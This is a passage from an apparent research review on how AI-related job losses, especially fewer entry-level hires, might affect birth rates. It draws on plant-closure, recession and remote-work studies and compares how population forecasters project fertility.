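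Both sets of results can be right. Benefits in the Nordic countries had already replaced most of the lost income, so the remaining effect on births may have come from harms that money doesn't offset, such as damage to a woman's career or doubts about her future work. The American study mostly concerns people who were short of cash, and the effects were largest among younger and Black women. The Nordic closures affected settled workers, and in Finland births fell mainly among highly educated women. If so, cash would protect births most among poorer couples and less among women who had invested heavily in a career.

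American unemployment benefits also differ in that they cover a temporary loss. Most states pay them for about half a year, and most recipients expect to work again. A woman who conceives during a slump may have a small child just as jobs return, so Dettling and Kearney argue that couples have little reason to use a short recession to have a baby. They accept that the argument changes if the loss is permanent. If AI permanently eliminated a parent's job, that parent would give up little pay by caring for a child throughout the early years, and a full replacement income could raise births above their earlier level, as it did in the budget model's worked example.

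Other effects of permanent job loss could outweigh this. Cash would not restore a career, and it might do little for a man whose standing with potential partners depended on having a job. Displaced couples deciding whether to have a child would also need to trust a government to keep paying for about two decades. Alaska's dividend has changed from year to year by more than many families could plan around, and Spain ended its baby payment after three and a half years.

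No trial has permanently replaced wages for a whole population. Alaska's payment is permanent and nearly universal but far too small to live on. The Swedish lottery instalments were large enough, but they went to a few hundred winners in a country where almost everyone else still worked.

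## Which workers AI displaces and how that differs from earlier shocks

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment in the United States. The clearest warning sign is that employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs that AI can partly do. Plant-closure studies are therefore a limited guide to AI's effects, because they follow established workers who lost their jobs, and AI has not yet displaced many established workers.

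### Jobs at the end of 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because about 178,000 people left the labour force. One economist Rainey quotes calls this a "low hire, low fire" economy, which is hardest on people looking for a first job. In October, unemployment was 7.5% among people aged 20 to 24 and 2.6% among graduates aged 25 and over (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026).

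Researchers look for an effect of AI by comparing occupations by their AI exposure, the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure does not measure job loss, because a firm may hire more workers when AI makes them more productive.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month and sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the more exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

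The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost or left their jobs. Some of those who weren't hired probably found jobs less exposed to AI, since total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 2%. The decline in young people's employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and employment did not follow the same pattern where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

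### How much of the decline is due to AI

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The rise closely followed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also see some earlier differences in trend, but their estimate for young workers barely changes when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked.

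Two other checks weaken their result more. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 to 9 percentage points. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points, not clearly different from zero, in a national survey.

Danish evidence points to an even smaller role for AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to official records. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users and ruled out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Early-career employment had fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the decline.

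Those records end in December 2024. Frank and colleagues note that the length of task AI models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, so the Danish study measures the effect of much weaker AI than today's. The study could also miss firms that hire less now because they expect AI to do the work later. But Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of what it could automate but did not change their hiring plans.

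Young graduates may be struggling for reasons other than AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes their difficulties to low hiring across all industries. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York blame remote work, because it makes new staff harder to train, according to CBS News. The Daily Upside reports that the researchers attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026.

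AI probably accounts for part of the fall in entry-level hiring, since the fall is largest among the least experienced workers and where AI replaces tasks. Nobody has yet shown how large that part is.

### AI compared with closures, recessions and robots

| | Plant closures | Recessions | Robots | AI by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | Settled workers | All ages, with lasting harm to the young | Factory workers of all ages | Mainly people aged 22–25 |
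| Sex | Both | Both | Mostly men in the United States | Women more exposed |
| Education | All levels | Less educated people more often out of work | Graduates gained | Graduates and office workers more exposed |
| Speed | At once | Months | Decades | Several years so far |
| Similar jobs | Usually available | Return with the recovery | Fewer in factories, more in services | Fewer in call centres, unclear elsewhere |

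The best guide on age is Currie and Schwandt's study of American women who faced high unemployment at ages 20 to 24. Plant-closure studies have stronger designs, but they leave out most people at the start of their careers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that women are more exposed to AI than men on average, whereas robots and Chinese imports hurt American men more. The evidence from closures is therefore a better guide to AI's effects on women. The most relevant group is white-collar Austrian women, who had fewer children after a closure. But there is little sign yet of mass layoffs in white-collar work. In October 2026, unemployment among American office and administrative workers was 3.7%, slightly below the national rate of 3.9% before seasonal adjustment.

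Men have even gained some work from AI. Rainey attributes recent manufacturing growth partly to AI investment, and the sector added 101,000 jobs between December 2025 and October. Factory jobs go mostly to men, so this resembles, on a very small scale, the fracking boom, which raised births. The extra work may end once companies have built the data centres and equipment they need.

In education, the workers AI displaces again most resemble the women who had most to lose from a workplace closure, such as the highly educated Finns and well-paid Austrians. The effects of robots are a poor guide because robots made graduates' skills more valuable.

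AI has so far changed employment faster than robots did but more slowly than a recession does. The gap for young workers grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, no faster than in the years before. Studies of robots and trade therefore fit the present pace best. If layoffs came suddenly, studies of recessions would be a better guide to the first year or two, but not after that, because the jobs might not return.

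The hardest point to judge is whether similar jobs remain, and call centres offer early evidence. Worldwide call centre employment is 5.3% below its peak in December 2023, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% moved into better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Many of these workers have moved to jobs that AI may also threaten.

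Danish textile workers harmed by Chinese competition are the best comparison for workers in a shrinking occupation such as call-centre work. Some of the Danish women near the end of their fertile years had more children. Call-centre workers may be more likely to delay having children, because they are often younger and Revelio Labs describes the work as a way into office jobs for women and young people.

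But demand for an exposed occupation can hold up. The Philippine outsourcing industry, which employs about 1.9 million people, was still growing in late 2026, though entry-level openings were a concern, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than others to switch occupations, and those who did tended to move to better-paid work.

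### Why a first job matters for a first birth

Many couples want steady work before they have a child, so a late first job can delay a first birth. If a woman wants two years of steady work first, and finds her first steady job at 26 instead of 23, she will start trying for a child at 28 instead of 25. She still has time for two or three children, but less time to recover from another setback, such as a separation or a second spell without work.

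Someone who has never had a job also has no earnings record. In countries where parental leave or unemployment benefits depend on past pay, she receives less than a displaced worker with ten years' experience. The generous benefits that softened the effects of the Nordic plant closures would therefore protect her less.

So far, AI may be affecting the quality of young people's jobs more than their number. Unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 27 rose to 5.7% at the end of 2025, according to the New York Fed. By November 2026 it had eased to 5.2%, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a local news report on the bank's figures. Over the same period, the share working in jobs that usually don't require a degree stayed at 42.5%.

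AI has not clearly raised unemployment among young graduates, so Currie and Schwandt's estimates imply little effect on births so far. But they suspected that births fall after a recession partly because men earn less, and graduates who spend their twenties in lower-paid jobs could have fewer children for the same reason, even if they never count as unemployed.

### Why graduates may lose the advantage they had with robots

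Generative AI is good at tasks people learn from textbooks, such as writing standard code or preparing routine legal documents. Experienced workers also know things nobody has written down, such as how to handle a difficult client. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this is why employers still want experienced staff but hire fewer beginners. First births rose among Swedish graduates in industries with many robots, but AI could turn that gain into a loss because new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge to offer.

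Older graduates might still benefit from AI, but mostly at ages when they are unlikely to have more children. In occupations where people use AI mainly to help with their own work, employment rose significantly only among workers over 40. It showed no clear gain among people in their thirties, who have many of the children born in rich countries.

Among occupations with few graduates, employment of young people also fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, so AI may not simply reverse earlier shocks by hurting graduates and helping everyone else. The difference extended to workers up to 30, which suggests that experience protects people without a degree less than it protects graduates. A receptionist and a junior programmer could both put off having children while a nurse and an electrician did not. In that case, the tasks people do at work would predict births better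 than their education does.

### People who keep their jobs

AI could also affect births among people who keep their jobs. *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) describes how it could do so by changing women's pay relative to men's, changing how employers monitor and schedule work, lengthening or shortening working hours, and reducing housework.

AI could raise or lower women's pay relative to men's. Adserà cites an International Monetary Fund report that found women more exposed to AI than men but also more likely to benefit from it, because many work in fields such as care and education, where AI may assist them without replacing them. In the budget model, higher pay for these women could raise or lower births, depending on how much other income the household has and how much of a mother's time a child takes.

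Working hours matter because parents need time as well as money. Adserà cites research by Jiang and colleagues (2025) suggesting that workers whom AI makes more productive may work longer hours, partly because employers can use AI to monitor them more closely. The Danish survey also gives little reason to expect more free time soon, since 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks.

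Automated scheduling could make childcare easier to arrange by letting parents swap shifts easily, or harder by letting employers change shifts at a day's notice. Adserà therefore considers the overall effect of these tools ambiguous.

### Jobs that people can do from home

The best evidence that flexibility affects births comes from remote work. *Work from Home and Fertility* (Davis, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) tested the link in three ways.

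- They surveyed people in 38 countries and added the children they already had to those they planned. Where both partners worked from home at least one day a week, women had 0.32 more children than where neither did. In the United States the difference was 0.47.
- They asked American workers how a lasting change would affect their plans. Women aged 20 to 39 said they would plan 0.15 more children if they gained the option to work from home, and 0.10 fewer if they lost it.
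- They compared American births before and after the pandemic. Where the share of job advertisements offering remote work rose by ten percentage points, the yearly birth rate of women in that occupation and state rose by 4.5%.

The survey comparison is the weakest of the three because it relies partly on stated plans and because people who want a large family may look for a job that lets them work from home. The comparison over time is more convincing, since few women could have chosen their occupation before 2020 expecting it to go remote. In the March version of the paper, Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2026) could not rule out that job choices explained part of the link. If the effect is real, the lasting rise in remote work led to about 68,000 extra American births in 2024, or roughly 2% of the total.

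AI threatens many jobs that can be done remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that only two occupations suited to remote work are among the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI. Much of the recent growth in American employment has been in health care, where most work must be done in person. A woman who moved from remote office work to a hospital job might earn a similar income but have fewer children because her work was less flexible.

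If AI reversed the whole rise in remote work since the pandemic and births responded equally in both directions, the United States would have about 68,000 fewer births a year. The total fertility rate would fall by about 0.03, even if everyone found another job. The plant-closure studies can't capture this effect because they cover closures from before remote work became common, so they may understate how much job loss would reduce births among office workers today.

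If AI eliminates remote jobs, parents would probably have fewer second and later children. Lu and colleagues (2025), cited by Aksoy and colleagues, found that remote work raised births mostly among women who already had a child. Entry-level job losses would instead delay first births, because young people could not start a career.

Young workers could gain a little if remote jobs disappeared. The unemployment rate of American graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% before the pandemic to 3.7% in 2022–2025. If remote work caused 64% of that rise, it added about 0.4 percentage points. At Currie and Schwandt's rate of 0.7% lower completed fertility for each point of unemployment, this would lower these graduates' completed fertility by about 0.3%. Davis and colleagues estimate a much larger effect in the other direction, a 2% gain in births from remote work. The two figures cover different groups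 and periods, but they suggest that remote work has raised births overall.

### Predictions of fewer births, and reasons to expect more

Most commentators who have written about AI and births expect births to fall. In the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, Daniel Hess, who campaigns for higher birth rates, argues that AI could lower the pay and status of young graduates, making them less attractive as partners. He also argues that it could hurt men's work more than women's, as the decline of manufacturing did, and worries that AI companions will replace dating.

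The hiring data support his concern about young graduates. The evidence for his concern about men is weaker, because women are more exposed to AI and men have gained some factory work from it. That could change if robots took over driving, construction and warehouse work.

Liang Jianzhang, the executive chairman of the travel company Trip.com, also expects AI to reduce entry-level jobs and offer endless entertainment. In Caixin's *The AI Economy Is Accelerating the Global Baby Bust* (2026), he adds that parents will spend more on each child's education to help the child compete for the remaining jobs. This is a new form of Duesenberry's objection to Becker, that parents who feel they must meet a rising standard can only have fewer children. But parents might also spend less on tutoring and university if they stopped believing that education led to a good job.

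AI could lead to more births by giving parents more free time. This could happen if AI made workers much more productive and governments or employers shortened the working week without cutting pay. Adserà thinks large-scale replacement of workers could lead to calls for such policies. So far, there is no sign that AI has reduced working hours, at least in Denmark.

Cheaper household help is another reason. Adserà describes a survey in which 65 AI researchers in Japan and the United Kingdom estimated that within a decade machines could take over 39% of the time people spend on unpaid domestic work. They estimated 44% for housework but only 28% for care. Hess doubts that robots will help much with children soon, since no robot can yet replace a human babysitter.

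The budget model gives a rough estimate of how much such help could raise births. In the earlier example, a child initially costs 45, of which 15 is the value of the mother's time. If machines took over 28% of that time for free, the cost would fall to 40.8 and births would rise by about 10%. For a mother whose wage had fallen to 20, the cost would fall only from 36 to 34.3, and births would rise by about 5%. Household robots would therefore raise births more among parents who still had well-paid jobs than among those who had lost income to AI and already had time to spare.

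## From job losses to population forecasts

If a tenth of the women of childbearing age in a rich country lost their jobs to AI, research on past economic shocks implies that women there would have between 0.003 and 0.14 fewer children on average. The low figure applies if most of those who lost jobs soon find similar work, and the high figure applies if jobs stay scarce for years. No major population forecast appears to allow for either effect, but these forecasts are often off by more than 0.14 births per woman.

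### One wave of layoffs

The calculations below are rough illustrations that apply published estimates to an imaginary country. These calculations do not appear in the original studies. The country has a TFR of 1.6, close to the American rate, and 10% of its women of childbearing age lose their jobs at about the same time.

Workplace closures in Austria lowered births by 5–10% over six years. If a tenth of women react in the same way, the TFR falls by between

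0.10 × 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.008

and

0.10 × 0.10 × 1.6 = 0.016

It would drop from 1.6 to about 1.59 and stay there for around six years. In Finland, couples had three fewer children for every 100 women who lost their jobs, which gives a much smaller figure:

0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003

The two results are more consistent than they seem. The Austrian percentage applies only to children born during the study's six years, about 0.43 per woman, so it amounts to 0.02–0.04 fewer children per displaced woman, or 0.002–0.004 fewer when averaged over all women in the country. The first calculation therefore estimates how far the TFR might fall for a few years, and the second estimates how far completed fertility might fall.

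Men's job losses would add little to the decline. They had no effect on births in Finland, and in Norway they lowered the chance of a second child by 3.7% over three years. If second births are a third of the total and a tenth of men lose their jobs, this would take another 0.002 off the TFR.

### Unemployment that lasts

Studies of recessions imply a much larger loss. Currie and Schwandt found that each extra percentage point of unemployment when women were aged 20–24 reduced conceptions by age 40 by 14.2 per 1,000 women. Ten points would mean 142 fewer conceptions per 1,000 women, or 0.14 per woman, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.26. The central estimate is nearly fifty times the Finnish one.

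Much of the gap arises because a lasting rise in unemployment involves far more job loss than a single wave of layoffs. If unemployment is ten percentage points higher for five years, the average worker spends an extra six months out of work. If each spell of unemployment lasts six months, that is an average of one extra spell per worker, ten times as many as when a tenth of workers lose their jobs once.

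That leaves a difference of about a factor of five. High unemployment also affects the pay, expectations and marriage prospects of people who keep their jobs, effects that closure studies mostly miss. Age matters too, because Currie and Schwandt found a clear lasting loss only among women who were in their early twenties. Chance could also explain some of the difference, since the bottom of Currie and Schwandt's range is only about seven times the Finnish estimate.

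Multiplying by ten also assumes that the tenth percentage point of unemployment reduces births as much as the first. American unemployment rose by about five points in the Great Recession and then fell again, so a ten-point rise lasting five years is well outside recent experience. The true loss of births could be smaller if the couples most sensitive to unemployment react to the first few points, or larger if families run out of savings and stop expecting a recovery. If the effect stayed proportional, fifty points of unemployment would reduce fertility by 0.7 births per woman, but no evidence supports that figure.

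The TFR could initially fall by more than completed fertility eventually does. A ten-point rise in unemployment would lower the TFR by 0.11 at the rate Comolli found in Europe and the United States, or by about 0.3 at the 2% per point that Dettling and Kearney found.

### People who never return to work

AI might instead leave some people permanently without work. The nearest evidence comes from Swedish registers, in which employed women had first children at 1.76 times the rate of women without a job. Suppose 85% of women who work become mothers and have just under 1.9 children each, for an average of 1.6 when childless women are included. If women who never work have first births at the lower rate throughout their lives, about 66% of them become mothers. If a tenth of women never work, the overall average falls by about 0.04 children per woman. If a tenth of men also never work, and this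 halves their rate of first births, the total loss would be a little under 0.09, assuming no couple includes both a jobless man and a jobless woman.

These figures may be too high, because illness keeps some people out of both work and parenthood. In the European studies that Alderotti and colleagues pooled, unemployed women were slightly more likely than employed women to have a child. But the calculation leaves out any effect on second births or on people who still have jobs.

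If the government replaced most of the lost pay, the fall in births might almost disappear. In Dettling and Kearney's estimates, unemployment hardly affected births where benefits replaced 78% of a typical woman's pay. With benefits at that level, a ten-point rise in unemployment would lower the TFR by only about 0.02. Births could also rise slightly. Single women in the Danish textile industry, whose incomes recovered with the help of benefits, had about 0.07 more children than similar women at other firms. If a tenth of all women reacted as they did, the average number of children per woman would rise by 0.007.

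| Scenario | Change in births per woman | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of women lose their jobs once and can find similar work | −0.003 (TFR −0.008 to −0.016 for about six years) | Finland, Austria |
| 10% of women, or of women and men, never work again | −0.04 to −0.09 | Sweden |
| Unemployment is ten points higher when women are 20–24 | −0.14 (−0.02 to −0.26) | United States |
| Jobs disappear but cash replaces most of the pay | −0.02 to +0.01 | United States, Denmark |

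The first row has the best evidence but least resembles an economy that no longer needs many workers. The last row is the weakest guide to such an economy because most of the Americans receiving benefits expected to work again within months. No study has followed a population in which a large share of couples permanently lost both incomes, with or without compensation. Studies of robots don't cover this case either, because most people who lost work to robots found other jobs.

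### How forecasters project births

Population forecasters start from the number of people of each age and sex. For each future year, they age everyone by one year, subtract deaths, add net migration, and add the births expected from the birth rate for women of each age. They mostly agree on this arithmetic but not on which birth rates to use.

The United Nations takes future birth rates from a statistical model called BayesTFR, which combines each country's own history with patterns from other countries. Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, describe how it works. One part of the model covers the long decline from large families to small ones. After that decline, a second part draws the TFR back towards a long-run level for each country:

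next year's TFR = long-run level + ρ × (this year's TFR − long-run level) + a random change

Here ρ is a number below 1 that sets how slowly the gap closes. Forecasters run the model many times with different random changes, then report the middle result and a range around it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's long-run level is 1.6, ρ is 0.9 and AI has just lowered the TFR to 1.5. The formula gives 1.51 for the next year and about 1.57 after ten years. The forecast would show two-thirds of the loss disappearing within a decade, even if the jobs never came back. The UN re-estimates the long-run level as new data arrive, however, so a lasting fall would gradually lower the forecast.

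The Wittgenstein Centre, a research group in Vienna, divides populations by education as well as age and sex. Panels of demographers estimate where birth rates will settle in the long run. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, instead links birth rates to women's education, access to contraception, deaths among children under five and population density. Its forecast depends on how those four factors change and whether birth rates keep responding to them as they have in the past.

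The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for Congress, bases the fertility projection in *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) on an assessment of past trends, with separate rates for women born in the United States and women born abroad. It projects that the rate for women under 30 will fall from 0.74 births per woman in 2026 to 0.60 in 2056, while the rate for women 30 and older will rise from 0.85 to 0.93.

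| Forecaster | Area and year | TFR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Nations | World, 2100 | about 1.8 |
| Wittgenstein Centre | World, 2095–2100 | about 1.7 |
| IHME | World, 2100 | 1.59 |
| CBO | United States, 2056 | 1.53 |
| US Census Bureau | United States, 2056 | 1.60 |
| Social Security trustees | United States, 2056 | 1.90 |

The UN does not appear to have revised its projections in 2026. In September, its population website still presented the 2024 edition as its flagship report, and in July Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), an Austrian news report, still gave that edition's figure of 10.3 billion people in the 2080s.

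### Whether jobs or AI enter the forecasts

None of the four forecasts seems to use employment to predict births. The UN model uses only past birth rates, and none of IHME's four factors measures work or income. The Wittgenstein Centre's experts can consider AI when they choose long-run fertility levels, but the Centre's model has no variable for it.

CBO uses its population projection to forecast unemployment, but it doesn't mention any effect of the economy on birth rates when it explains how it projects fertility. If CBO raised its unemployment forecast because of AI, its projected birth rates would presumably stay the same until the official data showed a change.

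AI could still affect IHME's forecast through education. The model would probably project fewer births if young women stayed at university longer because entry-level jobs were scarce, and more if they stopped studying because a degree no longer led to a job. Neither projection would account for how losing work affects a couple's plans to have children.

Adding an AI effect to these forecasts would also risk counting it twice. CBO projects a fall of 0.14 in births to women under 30, which happens to equal the loss in the unemployment scenario. CBO attributes much of that fall to women having children later. If AI were one reason they kept doing so, the projection would already include part of its effect.

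### The usual size of forecasting errors

Ciganda and colleagues tested the UN's model by giving it only the data available in 1995, 2000 and 2006, then comparing its forecasts for the next fifteen years with what happened in 144 countries and territories. The typical error was 0.173 births per woman, which is larger than the central estimate of the effect of ten extra percentage points of unemployment and more than fifty times the estimated effect of a single wave of layoffs.

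Official American forecasts differ by even more. The Social Security trustees project a TFR for 2056 that is 0.37 higher than CBO's, because they assume that women will eventually have many more of the births they postpone. CBO also cut its projection for 2055 from 1.60 to 1.53 between January 2025 and January 2026, citing lower birth figures for 2024, less immigration and a new method for projecting births to women born in the United States and abroad. The 2025 birth data imply a TFR of 1.57, already slightly below the 1.58 CBO projects for 2026.

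If a country's TFR in 2040 turned out to be 0.1 below the forecast, that alone would be weak evidence of an effect from AI. Similar shortfalls in many countries would be somewhat stronger evidence, especially if they were largest where AI had displaced the most workers. But forecasters often make the same mistake in several countries at once, so even shared shortfalls could have another cause.

An effect smaller than the usual forecast error can still be worth including. A lasting loss of work would push births in one direction year after year, while forecast errors go in both directions and partly cancel out across countries and years.

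### Turning points the models missed

Forecasts have often failed when birth rates changed direction. Starting from 2006 data, the UN's model predicted that birth rates would recover in South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, but all four fell. Ciganda and colleagues attribute the declines to people marrying later or not at all, in places where few couples had children outside marriage. A model based only on past birth rates cannot detect such a change until births have fallen, and it would also miss the effect of a collapse in entry-level hiring until then.

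Forecasts have missed increases too. In Kazakhstan, the TFR kept rising after 2006 although the UN's model predicted a fall.

The UN first used only 21 countries where birth rates had risen again, 19 of them in Europe, to estimate the part of its model that predicts recovery. Most such recoveries have not lasted. By 2006, 55 countries and territories had recorded a TFR below 1.5. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of the 40 have since dropped back below 1.5.

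Ciganda and colleagues instead trained a small neural network on the birth histories of 230 countries and territories, without any assumption about recovery. It was about as accurate as the UN's model overall, and more accurate where birth rates were already very low. A much simpler regression matched most of its performance. In the historical data, TFRs below about 1.5 tended to rise a little over the next fifteen years, and higher ones tended to fall. In the UN's model, the dividing line was 1.66.

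This difference matters for a country like the United States, whose TFR of 1.57 lies between the two lines. The UN's approach implies that the rate will stay stable or rise slightly, while the historical pattern implies a slight fall. Of 130 countries and territories, the network projects that 58 will have a TFR below 1.5 in 2038, while the UN projects 42. Ciganda and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot anticipate changes without precedent. If AI-driven job loss is such a change, their forecast would miss it too.

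World population forecasts have also changed a lot. The UN now expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did in 2013, according to Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024). Over about the same period, the UN's estimate of the chance that world population will peak this century rose from 30% to 80%, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*.

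### A world already below replacement

Some economists think the UN's figures are still too high. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that the world's fertility rate is probably already below replacement. According to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, they expect world population to peak in 2056, about three decades earlier than the UN projects.

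Nobody can directly check whether the world's fertility is above or below replacement level, because many countries do not record all their births. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists three estimates of the world's TFR, ranging from 2.2 to 2.29. Replacement level for the world as a whole is also above 2.1, so with a small error in the data, the true TFR could be on either side of it.

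The UN also assumes the decline will slow sharply. It put the world's TFR at 2.25 in 2023, 12% lower than ten years earlier, and projects 2.2 for 2030, according to the Washington Examiner's *The world’s birthrate may already be below replacement level*. If the rate kept falling at the pace of those ten years, it would drop below 2.1 in about 2029.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick separated the birth rates of 236 countries since 1950 into a part that all countries share and a trend specific to each, according to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). The shared part peaked in 1978. The national trend is downward in 219 countries and levelling off in none. Most of the recent decline has been in poor and middle-income countries, and among women with less money and schooling.

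That pattern makes AI an unlikely explanation for the decline so far. The workers most exposed to AI include many graduates and office staff, while the decline is mostly in births to poorer women, many of them in countries with relatively little office work. For the same reason, a fall in births among displaced office workers in rich countries would change the world total very little at first.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suggest that "modernity itself" explains the decline, because a society of large organisations and formal credentials makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They call this a conjecture and reach it mainly by finding fault with other explanations. They also argue that it takes very little to lower a generation's average from 1.8 children per woman to 1.3, because nobody can have a fraction of a child. A fall of that size still means that half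 of all women have one child fewer, or that a smaller group has two or three fewer. In Austria and Finland, losing a job changed the outcome for only two to four women in every hundred, which is fewer than one would expect if so many couples were close to choosing a smaller family.

In their conclusion, they expect a small rebound once women stop postponing births, followed by a TFR near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe. They add that AI could change all of this, but don't say in which direction or by how much.

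### What a small lasting change adds up to

A fall in the TFR from 1.6 to 1.5 compounds if it lasts, though it looks minor beside these uncertainties. With a replacement level of 2.1, each generation is about 76% as large as the one before it at a TFR of 1.6 (1.6 ÷ 2.1), and about 71% as large at 1.5.

| Generation | Births at a TFR of 1.6 | Births at a TFR of 1.5 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
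| Starting generation | 100 | 100 | None |
| Children | 76 | 71 | −6% |
| Grandchildren | 58 | 51 | −12% |
| Great-grandchildren | 44 | 36 | −18% |

After three generations, the lower fertility rate leaves about 18% fewer births than a rate of 1.6 would. Most of the decline would happen even at 1.6, which reduces the number of births by more than half.

Postponement lowers the TFR only temporarily. If the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year annually for ten years but family size stays the same, the TFR falls from 1.6 to 1.44, a bigger drop than in the table, and then recovers. The country loses about one year's worth of births during that decade. Each later generation is as large as it would have been but is born later. A population forecast therefore depends more on how many of the missing births eventually happen than on how far the TFR drops in the first few years.

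Cohen (2026), in *Inflaming population decline with math (generations bonus edition)*, objects to using calculations like the one in the table to describe the near future. Real populations contain people of every age, and many countries still have large groups of adults born when birth rates were higher. In his simulation of the United States with a TFR of 1.5 and no immigration, the population takes a hundred years to fall by 54%. He also notes that a European TFR of 1.5 supposedly makes the next generation 25% smaller, while the UN projects that Europe's population will fall by only about 7% in thirty years. His objection concerns the speed of the decline, so the 18% gap between the two paths would still appear, but it would take about ninety years.

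Even the unemployment scenario would change the American population only slightly over the next thirty years. CBO projects an average of 3.3 million births a year between 2036 and 2055. If women of all ages had 0.14 fewer children, there would be roughly 300,000 fewer births a year, or six million over those two decades. That is less than 2% of the 364 million people CBO projects for 2056.

The workforce would change later still. Dettling and Pardue (2026) compared a future of continued low fertility in the United States with one in which the TFR returned to replacement level in 2026, and found that the number of working-age people would differ little for decades. A child born in 2030 would not turn 22 until 2052.

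## Whether AI-era welfare policy should count effects on population

Fewer births would probably do less economic harm in a country where machines did most of the work, especially if taxes on capital paid for pensions. The better reason to count births in welfare policy is that many people want children they never have. A government can compare policies by their effect on births, alongside poverty, employment and cost, without wanting births to rise.

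### Output when fewer people are born

Low birth rates do not seem to have left countries with smaller economies so far. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) compared countries' birth rates in 1950 with their economic growth from 1970 to 2020, when people born around 1950 were of working age. The twenty-year gap reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of growth on births for an effect of births on growth. Countries with one fewer birth per 100 people ended up with about 27% higher GDP per working-age adult and about the same total GDP. Similarly, across American labour markets, a birth rate one percentage point lower in 1940 went with wages roughly 15% higher by 2020, according to NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026).

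Acemoglu and colleagues think a shortage of young workers pushed firms to invest in labour-saving technology. Countries with fewer births later exported a larger share of high-tech goods, and their productivity grew faster. The estimated productivity gain was about 15%, more than the roughly 10% needed to make up for the missing workers. Deaths in the Second World War also fit this explanation. Military deaths, mostly of young men, predicted higher output per working-age adult in later decades, while civilian deaths predicted lower output. The direct evidence on automation is weaker, since automation patents rose by a statistically significant amount only in the first decade.

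The result for total output is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% lower to 30% higher. That range does not rule out harm, though Seager, in *The Technology Connection*, a column for the campaign group Population Connection, describes the harm as "None. Zero. Zip". The economics blogger Noah Smith says that the gain in output per adult loses statistical significance in the main country comparison after adjusting for schooling, urbanisation and region. He suspects that the American result reflects talented people moving to coastal cities that already had low birth rates.

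*Niedrige Geburtenrate hatte keinen Effekt auf das Wirtschaftswachstum* (Prettner, Kuhn and Ludwig, 2026), a set of expert comments collected by Science Media Center Germany, reports disagreement among other economists about how convincing the historical evidence is, and doubt about whether it applies today. Klaus Prettner, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, praised the methods and noted that earlier studies had already found ways economies compensate for fewer births, such as more people working and better education.

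Today's lowest birth rates are far outside the range the study covers. Smith quotes Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's calculation that a population with a TFR of 1.56 would shrink to about 40% of its size in a century, while one with a TFR of 0.75 would shrink to about 3.5%. Smith also cites Hayashi (2025), who found that lower birth rates helped economies where fertility was above replacement level and hurt those where it was below. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that Hayashi's result depends on the exact sample and method.

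This dispute is about the whole decline in births, and AI's share of it may be small. In the unemployment scenario, the United States would have about 300,000 fewer births a year, or less than 0.1 per 100 people. At the rate Acemoglu and colleagues estimate, a drop of that size would raise GDP per working-age adult by about 2% after half a century.

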